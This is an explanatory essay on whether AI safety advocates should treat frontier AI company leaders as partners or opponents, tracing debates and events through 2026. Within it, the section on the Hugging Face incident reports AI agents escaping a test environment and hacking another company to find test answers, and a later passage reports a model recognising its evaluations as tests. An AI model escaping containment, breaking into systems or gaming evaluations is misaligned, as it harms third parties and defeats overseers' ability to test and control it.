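# Cooperation or opposition in dealing with the leaders of AI companies

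## Who deals with AI company leaders, and what cooperation and opposition mean

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be safer disagree about how to treat the executives who build it. Some would work with them, some see them as opponents whom outsiders must constrain, and some would decide based on each company's conduct. For years the disagreement stayed mostly among a small circle of researchers and donors. It became a public debate in the second half of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems and several chief executives said that development should slow.

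### The companies and those who try to influence them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic with former colleagues in 2021. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. Elon Musk's xAI and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta compete with these companies. The leaders disagree about how fast to move. In September 2026, The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* placed Amodei among those who wanted to slow down, Hassabis and Zuckerberg in the middle, and Altman and Musk among those whose positions had shifted. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry's chips, was among those who wanted to go faster.

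Outsiders deal with AI company leaders in different ways. Funders can offer money and ask for influence in return. Academic researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, have expertise and a public voice. Evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research study how AI models behave, but they can see little of what matters unless a company gives them access to its models and their records. Campaigners can act without the companies' permission. The nonprofit ControlAI lobbies for regulation, and Elliot Callender, a protest organiser who spoke to Marketplace, spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI.

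Only governments can compel a company to act, and they have not always wanted to. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened a formal investigation into the OpenAI break-in and wrote to Altman for details. That month, President Trump rejected the executives' own calls to limit the technology.

Employees work for AI companies but can also appeal to people outside them. In July 2026, 1,224 employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work and outside checks can keep up. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so at that point the employees and their employers wanted the same thing. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and endorsed the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open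 Letter*.

Two months later, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then helped train new models at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reported Coxon's post, which said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), workers at the companies then pressed their executives for a pause, and some joined a new Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, meant to help employees hold companies to their safety promises. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the effort, told staff to consider leaving but also to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

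People also move between AI companies and outside organizations, so anyone who proposes to treat "the companies" as friends or enemies is talking partly about former colleagues. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their own careers. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent group that studies AI misalignment, before he joined OpenAI. Korbak came from Anthropic.

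### Belief, wording and instrument

People who argue over whether to be "hostile" to AI companies tend not to distinguish between what someone believes about the leaders' motives, how they speak about the leaders, and what they do to influence them.

The last of these, the instrument, comes in two broad kinds. Cooperative engagement means seeking safety gains with a company's consent, through advice, joint research, agreed access, employment or negotiated commitments. Adversarial engagement means seeking them by imposing burdens or limits on the company without its consent, through public accusation, protest, lawsuits or binding law. Adversarial framing is wording that describes a company's leaders as enemies or wrongdoers, whatever instrument the speaker then uses. Senator Bernie Sanders uses it when he casts AI as a tool of "oligarchs". David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, has used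 similar framing against the companies' safety-minded critics, calling them a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Because consent separates cooperation from opposition, the same law can be cooperative towards one company and adversarial towards another. Amodei has asked Congress to give the government power to halt the development of a dangerous model. Such a law would bind Anthropic with its agreement but might bind a rival without it. Zuckerberg, for example, has warned that rules slowing American releases would give China the lead. A chief executive who supports legislation in general may also fight the clauses that would burden the company most.

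Some commentators hold that AI executives warn of extinction to advertise their products, or to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers with no company ties are just as worried. Amodei's history fits the first point. By his own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. This is decent evidence that the worry is sincere, but much weaker evidence of how a sincere person will behave with shareholders to satisfy and rivals a few months behind.

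Bengio takes a charitable view of AI company leaders but still favours forceful measures towards their companies. At a summit in Copenhagen in 2026, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said that the companies race fiercely even under leaders of goodwill, because a company that holds back will disappear. He proposed democratic rules that apply to all of them. In October he went further. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) acknowledged the constraints on chief executives and declined to judge staff who stay, but he asked those staff to quit. No company would agree to lose its safety researchers, however courteous the letter.

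People who distrust a company may also cooperate with it or try to persuade it. An evaluator who doubts a company's honesty may sign a contract with it for that reason, since a contract can give access to records that the company would otherwise describe in its own words. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, spend its lead on safety research, and then gamble on a decisive intervention in world affairs. CA23 calls the plan "deeply flawed" but presents the arguments for it first and ends with suggestions for the company and its employees.

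### How close the two sides were at the start

Safety advocates helped to create these companies. In 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community", and said that AI safety worked in much this way. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had written a 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hassabis had spoken of pausing as such systems came near, so that the best mathematicians could study them. When OpenAI's founders announced their organisation, they warned how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. Safety researchers later left OpenAI to build Anthropic as a more cautious rival. In Alexander's account, most of an early $580 million investment in Anthropic came from people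 in the rationalist and effective altruist movements, two overlapping communities that took AI risk seriously early on.

Alexander described the result as "a sort of alliance" and wanted to keep it, but he said he would accept regulation heavy enough to leave AI research to a few large firms working slowly, which he disliked on libertarian grounds. He also did not assume that founding motives would last. He did not know whether DeepMind's early ideals still influenced it under Google, and he thought it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic became like the other companies.

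The clearest early attempt to buy influence through partnership came in March 2017. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made AI risk a priority, recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

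Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected most of the deal's benefit to come from the partnership and comparatively little from the research it would fund. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk, and a funder already close to OpenAI could respond to whatever happened. It was right about OpenAI's importance, at least. It also judged OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with itself, but the people making that judgement had close ties to OpenAI. Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and OpenAI staff reviewed the announcement before it was published.

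Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the sum was still too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most likely the endorsement of a respected safety funder. Open Philanthropy's remark that OpenAI had significant other income gives some support to the premise that the money mattered little to OpenAI. But a board seat can make a company more respectable and still give its holder real influence.

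Open Philanthropy had set itself the fair test of whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but that is hard to judge from outside. A list of directors that OpenAI published a little over two years after its founding confirms that Karnofsky took the board seat and served alongside Altman. But when a director wins an argument in private, outsiders have little evidence of it.

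### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The AI agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, that the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, and that it did not know whose AI was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). According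 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour by agreement with OpenAI.

Hugging Face, the victim, chose to cooperate with OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The break-in led many AI researchers to question whether the companies could control the systems they were building at all. Coxon cited the break-in as one reason for resigning.

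### December 2026

By the end of the year, the chief executives were using language that their critics had used earlier. Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman, Musk and Hassabis voiced support. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposal would give them offices, badges and company laptops.

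On November 30 Amodei said that Anthropic, which had first sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He called this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, which the company said put it at a competitive disadvantage.

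None of this settled how outsiders should deal with them. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) granted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing, but added that it could be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. After Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz still judged the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Callender, the protester, wants advanced AI development to stop completely. Bengio, who doubts that regulation will come in time, wants safety-minded staff to take their skills elsewhere, including to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

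Korbak and two colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson that same month. The week after OpenAI fired all three of them, they told its oversight committees that nobody can steer safely towards superintelligence unless the people closest to the risks can work with one another and with outside experts in high trust.

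## The case for treating company leaders as partners

People can be pessimistic about AI and still support cooperation with AI companies. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch, who has spent most of his career on extinction risk, put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at about 20 percent. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and he wanted federal agencies to sanction Microsoft so heavily that it could no longer compete to build human-level AI. Yet he called himself a fan of OpenAI and asked people to stop vilifying it.

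Scott Alexander and Jacob Hilton made related arguments in 2022, as did Richard Ngo in 2024. Hilton and Ngo worked at OpenAI when they wrote. Between them, the three argue that a few executives make the decisive choices, that several of these executives fear a catastrophe too, and that outsiders need the information and access the executives control. Hostility may cut off both and drive away safety-minded staff. Attempts to constrain the companies can also look like a bid for power, which provokes resistance.

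### Worried leaders under pressure

Very few people may soon control the most important choices. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, argues that AI companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, with few humans still involved. She says 2027 could be the last year in which anyone but a top executive can make a difference. If so, persuading one executive could matter more than persuading a million voters.

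Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) gave a reason to think executives could be persuaded. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders understood the basic argument for worrying about extinction and cared about the risk, though they had other concerns too. He thought they disagreed with outside safety researchers mostly about facts, such as how suddenly AI would advance, and he expected clear evidence to change their minds.

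Two people whom Hilton thanked in that post later left OpenAI and criticised it. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling superintelligence, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo said the company was racing recklessly. Their testimony deserves weight because both saw the company from inside, but it mostly concerns the leaders' priorities. Hilton's account of the leaders' beliefs has held up better. Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*.

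A company leader can share the fear of an AI catastrophe and still race to build AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. According to Financial Express, he also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Anthropic kept building AI anyway, which fits Coxon's charge that its staff race because they trust no one else to act responsibly.

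Competition also limits what a willing chief executive can do. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of its tests as tests, but OpenAI released it anyway. Like Bengio, Rodriguez blames competition, since rivals can use any delay to win over customers, investors and researchers. According to Isaac and Conger, fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also made a joint slowdown harder.

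Supporters of partnership can answer that this is why leaders' consent to binding rules matters. In 2022 Alexander thought that safety advocates might help the companies draft regulation. By 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft federal law. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, objected that the draft would make it extremely hard to stop a company from doing something dangerous. The government would have to prove an imminent risk in court, and any order to stop would expire after 45 days. Alexander was right that a leading company would help write the rules, but that role also lets the company propose weak ones.

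### What hostility might cost

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed what safety advocates stood to lose by turning on the companies. The companies' safety teams had good funding and access to the latest models, which he thought was because the companies liked AI safety. Most AI researchers who didn't work on safety felt neutral or positive about it. He feared that if advocates tried to stop AI research altogether, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, and fewer would switch to safety work. The companies were also listening to a proposal for a shared policy on publishing dangerous results.

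Critch worried more that attacks on OpenAI would discourage candour. OpenAI had released its products to the public, testified to Congress and published its views on governing superintelligence. This gave critics more to attack, so they attacked OpenAI more than companies that had disclosed less. Critch called this "shooting the messenger" and expected other companies to learn that openness invites attack and disclose less. The public would then know less about the danger.

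Critch's example was Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta. Critch had once found LeCun's views thoughtful, including the view that AI would need well-written laws as well as technical alignment. He recalled that between roughly 2015 and 2020 many safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun, and that LeCun's public arguments then got much worse. Critch partly blamed the advocates and feared the same would happen with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Some readers replied that rudeness does not excuse a prominent scientist for repeating bad arguments. That is a fair point about blame, but Critch's practical advice still holds, because insulting people is a poor way to persuade them. The example is weak evidence, since it rests on Critch's recollection of how LeCun's tone changed, and LeCun's job at Meta might explain the change equally well.

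Critch wanted Microsoft banned from training large models because it had deployed AI recklessly. Other readers pointed out that Microsoft could deploy AI that way only because OpenAI had partnered with it, and they thought this result had been predictable. One of them also guessed that systems like ChatGPT had arrived three to seven years sooner because of OpenAI. On that view, thanking OpenAI for alerting the public would mean thanking it for warning of a danger it had helped create. Another reader answered that the extra years would have helped little, because researchers who had never seen a large language model were mostly working on the wrong problems.

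As a remedy for the Microsoft deal, Critch proposed that more responsible investors buy OpenAI back from Microsoft. But he also called Microsoft's earlier support for OpenAI positive, and he never explained why OpenAI should not be blamed for choosing such a partner. This objection weakens his praise for OpenAI more than his warning about how companies respond to blame.

Part of that warning came true. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted on the public forum of the activist group PauseAI, and that PauseAI condemned the attack while many people on social media cheered it.

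There is much less evidence of the loss of candour that Critch predicted. The companies faced far harsher criticism in 2026 than in 2023, yet their leaders talked more openly about danger. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz credits OpenAI and Anthropic with publishing reports of misaligned behaviour by their models. Rodriguez notes that both companies had begun to let independent evaluators see their work. This trend runs against Critch's prediction, although the companies might have disclosed even more if they had been treated more gently.

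Public anger has made at least one AI company less secretive. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or admitting that they had signed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice. The episode also weakens Critch's 2023 judgement that OpenAI behaved much as its public statements had led him to expect.

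### Shame and the race

Alexander also argued that hostility would most hurt the companies most sensitive to shame, even if none of them retaliated. In 2022 he thought those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff mixed with safety advocates and took their arguments seriously. He expected that if these companies slowed down, the lead would pass to those just behind, such as Facebook and Salesforce, and then to China. He asked readers to choose between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. He thought OpenAI would at least try whatever half-finished safety methods existed by then.

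Alexander said he had made up the dates, and the conclusion depends on them. Four extra years might not justify ending up with a less careful developer, but he granted that thirty might, if researchers used them to transform alignment. Even so, he called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". His guess about the runners-up was half right. Salesforce never became a serious contender, but Chinese start-ups produced competitive models, as Isaac and Conger note.

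Wiblin shares much of this view of the companies but concludes the opposite. He argues that public criticism has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because many employees want to do the right thing. The companies also fear that staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make recruitment harder. If shame works best on the more careful companies, that is a reason to shame them. Events in 2026 support his view that these companies respond to criticism. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all signed the July letter on pacing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern among staff. Whether such pauses help depends on what the less careful companies do in the meantime.

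Alexander returned to the question in the autumn of 2026 with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that a company should stop at once, whatever its rivals do, and that its safety-minded staff should quit. He preferred Plan A, a pause agreed between governments, but wanted to keep Plan C open as a fallback. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously build the largest lead they can, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use the time this gives them to make it safe. Persuading those companies to stop now may raise the odds of Plan A but damages Plan C. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C at least a 90 percent chance of working, though he expected the real world to fall well short of it.

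Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this was functionally the same plan as the crudest nationalism. Both assume that "we" are the good side and must therefore get to dangerous AI first, and every side in a race thinks that about itself. Alexander answered, in a passage quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he would most prefer a pause among all parties, followed by a pause among the more careful companies. His answer shows that he doesn't want a race, but Plan C still requires outsiders to trust a company's own judgement that it is one of the careful ones.

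Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), argued that the choice Alexander offered left out an option. A company could stop training its most capable models, move the people involved to alignment and products, and start again if no one else followed. It would lose some time but could rejoin the race. Alexander's view of what is possible has also shifted since 2022, when an agreement with China sounded "really hard" to him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he promoted a proposal centred on joint regulation with China.

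### Why safety advocates can look like a threat

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, July 2024) is about the safety movement more than the companies. It described the movement as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its own power, whatever its members want the power for. The movement raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and models from being released. Ngo did not call this selfish, and he accepted that nobody gets anything done without some of it. He thought the movement did more of it than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels such urgency and recruits from a narrow elite.

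The next step in the argument is that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power. Outsiders cannot easily check a group's motives, and people who simply want power also offer good arguments for getting it. Outsiders therefore look at who would end up stronger, so a sound proposal can provoke resistance as easily as a bad one. Ngo saw this reaction in the attacks on billionaire funding of AI safety, in conspiratorial press coverage, and in the rise of a movement to speed up open-source AI.

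He expected the risk to grow. People who took AI seriously early could gain enormous power if it became as important as they believed. But as more people saw what was at stake, some who were far better at political fights would join in. That would make it harder to carry out a plan that relied on safety advocates winning those fights.

Ngo first proposed two remedies. One was to seek legitimacy by informing the public and designing ways to stop power from concentrating in anyone's hands. The other was to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI, because the evidence would eventually worry any sensible person. Ngo later added a third remedy, which was to give up the idea that it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone with that aim will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan. Those people resist, the planner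 becomes more anxious and seeks more control, and the resistance grows. Ngo advised people instead to make contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated.

Readers pointed out that Ngo's employer, OpenAI, was seeking more power than any company before it, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. Ngo had acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but said that everyone already knew this. Others doubted that the safety movement was unusual, since environmentalists also want to reorganise much of society and met resistance mainly because they imposed costs on polluters. This second objection weakens Ngo's case more, because if any effective limit on a company will provoke a fight, the movement cannot prevent one by being more modest, though modesty may affect how many bystanders side with the company.

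Ngo's prediction that more people would become worried as AI improved has clearly held. By October 2026, two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, thought AI was moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. A later reviewer of Ngo's post gave it a score of zero, arguing that American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent and that advocates can do little about it. So far, the public's worry has crossed party lines more than the reviewer feared.

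### Staying inside

A researcher who joins or stays at a frontier developer is betting a career on partnership with its leaders. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research argued for doing so even at a bad company. Shlegeris imagined a developer in a rush, whose leaders pay lip service to AI risk but do not take misalignment seriously, though ten employees do. Those employees can gather evidence of danger to win support, install measures that make it harder for an AI system to escape human control, and try to build a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the safety work.

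Shlegeris pictured ten people inside an AI company who were worried about the risk but had almost no authority. They would have perhaps 3 percent of the company's computing power, and could act only while the company found it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures would therefore have to use few resources and could not slow down anyone else's work. Many more worried people would be outside the company than inside, so he urged outsiders to develop methods that the ten could adopt. He thought ten such people could substantially reduce the risk, and he usually advised safety staff against leaving a company that had very few of them. He did not apply this advice to Anthropic, which already had many.

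Several readers thought that he had made the job sound too easy. One said that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, and estimated that the ten employees would probably get 0.3 percent of computing power. Another warned that a company might wall its safety staff off from other teams, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. Safety staff can also be fired. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, accusing them of leaking information about its experiments with a model design that could make AI reasoning harder to monitor. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that the accusations were probably false.

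Critics of working inside AI companies add that safety staff can do harm even when they do their jobs well. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* calls this safetywashing, using safety work to look responsible without reducing risk. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that visible safety teams help a company recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians, and that managers can reassign the researchers to other work. But insiders may be the only people able to warn of danger. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which opposes taking these jobs, presents this argument before replying to it. As companies use more unreleased models in secret, outsiders will find it harder to know when one has become dangerous.

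It is also unclear how much outside hostility contributes to safety staff leaving. Shlegeris had spoken to many people who left AI companies over safety, and said most had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. One former OpenAI employee replied that untrustworthy leadership was a significant reason they left. Mowshowitz reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and blamed the company's culture. These people were reacting to their employers, but outside hostility could still put off researchers who have not yet joined the field, as Alexander fears.

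80,000 Hours describes its advice as "it's complicated". It says that some safety, security and policy jobs at the companies are probably among the most useful anywhere, because insiders can work with stronger models, more computing power and better information. It also suggests that one careful company can influence others. Anthropic published rules in 2023 for how it would handle increasingly dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. But 80,000 Hours warns against most other jobs at the companies because their main effect is to speed up AI. It rejects the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, since companies presumably hire whoever they expect to do it best. High pay may also make it hard to leave, and colleagues may slowly change a newcomer's mind about the risks. Arden Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at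 a frontier AI company?* that events between mid-2023 and mid-2024 had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about these jobs.

Its advice became more urgent in late 2026. On October 22, Wiblin told staff at the companies to ask whether their project was their best chance to delay AI systems that improve themselves, or to keep such systems from going disastrously wrong. Anyone who decided it wasn't should move immediately, according to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026). In November, Wiblin asked staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. This is less drastic than Bengio's call for safety-minded staff to leave, but much more confrontational than being quietly helpful.

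Coxon's resignation suggests that employees who quit and employees who stay can help each other's efforts. Isaac and Conger reported that after Coxon quit, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what "we've all been saying". Workers then pressed their executives for a pause, which they could do because they still worked for them.

Alexander wants such employees to organise. In Astral Codex Ten, he argued that top AI researchers are so scarce that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to quit. Staff at two rival companies could also agree to refuse the same dangerous project, so that neither company had to fear the other would go ahead with it. He conceded that some such deals might be on the edge of legality. He also told employees to hurry, because AI could start to replace AI researchers as early as 2027, and they would lose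 their bargaining power along with their jobs.

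## The case for treating company leaders as opponents

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he expected that it would have to compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he told Axios that he had not seen it do so (*Scoop*, 2026). He reasoned that a company under pressure to race must "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of lying. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, drawing on his interview with the Wall Street Journal, says that he found the company's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

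Many people who see the companies as opponents argue that competition and investors determine what a company does, whatever its leaders intend. Other critics say that particular leaders have shown they cannot be trusted. Some also object that private executives, even well-meaning ones, have no right to decide how much risk everyone else must bear. The same person can hold all three views, but the remedies differ. A better chief executive might solve a problem of character, but would change little if competition is to blame. If the problem is that executives have no right to make the decision, it would remain even with an honest leader and no competitors.

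### A race that good intentions do not stop

Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months. TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he left because he had decided that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control, rather than because of any single breakthrough. His Anthropic shares would have vested two months later, but he kept his OpenAI shares.

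Before leaving, he talked to many colleagues and found that most shared his worry. He told TIME that they stayed out of fatalism. They had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. At a minimum, he wants the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, in which AI models speed up the development of their successors. According to CTech, he wrote in his resignation post that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

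About two weeks before Coxon quit, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Benton does not single out OpenAI, and thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped, because if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and if it carries on, they may take part in enormous harm.

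Benton thinks just holding AI progress at its current speed could be a win, and that engineers could build the tools to do it. Political will and legal protection against antitrust claims are missing. Benton doubts political will can grow while the public cannot see what happens inside the companies, where an AI system could get out of control without anyone outside knowing. So Benton asks the public to demand more disclosure about how fast capabilities are growing, stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and independent checks that each company's safety rules meet a minimum standard.

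Much of the evidence for this diagnosis comes from the companies. In their July letter on pacing, reproduced by Mowshowitz, employees wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet by August 28, while the industry was still reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nolan also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

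Competition does not decide everything, though. OpenAI paused training on most of its capable models in September, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks soon after its shares began trading. Neither would have happened if investors dictated every decision. Yoshua Bengio holds that the race is dangerous whatever the leaders' character, but in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* he called it the product of the companies' own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, and then advised the Council not to count on it. Competition still limits how far and how long a willing leader can hold back, and a delay of six weeks gives safety researchers very little time.

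### Doubts about particular leaders

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies to the manifesto in which Amodei called for slower progress. Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting manifestos by technology executives, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but does not believe the same of Altman or Musk. He thinks even Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

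People who worked for these leaders have described related problems. Coxon told TIME that OpenAI leaked so much that it was hard to talk candidly inside the company, which made it harder to tell what its executives really thought. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sharma didn't say exactly why he was leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about any one leader.

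A more persuasive argument for distrust is that outsiders are bad at judging character. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, worried that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders. He said he was only marginally better at telling their moral character apart from that of FTX's leaders, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in a fraud. He objected to a plan that depended on a judgement he could not make, but did not claim that Anthropic's leaders were dishonest. Broken promises would be better evidence than impressions of sincerity, and critics of OpenAI and Anthropic often cite them.

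Karpf's distinction between a sincere Amodei and an insincere Altman has little effect on what he recommends. He wants governments to oversee both.

### Who may decide how much risk to take

Karpf mainly objects that Amodei expects the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Karpf replies that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and that the threat of heavy fines gives them their power.

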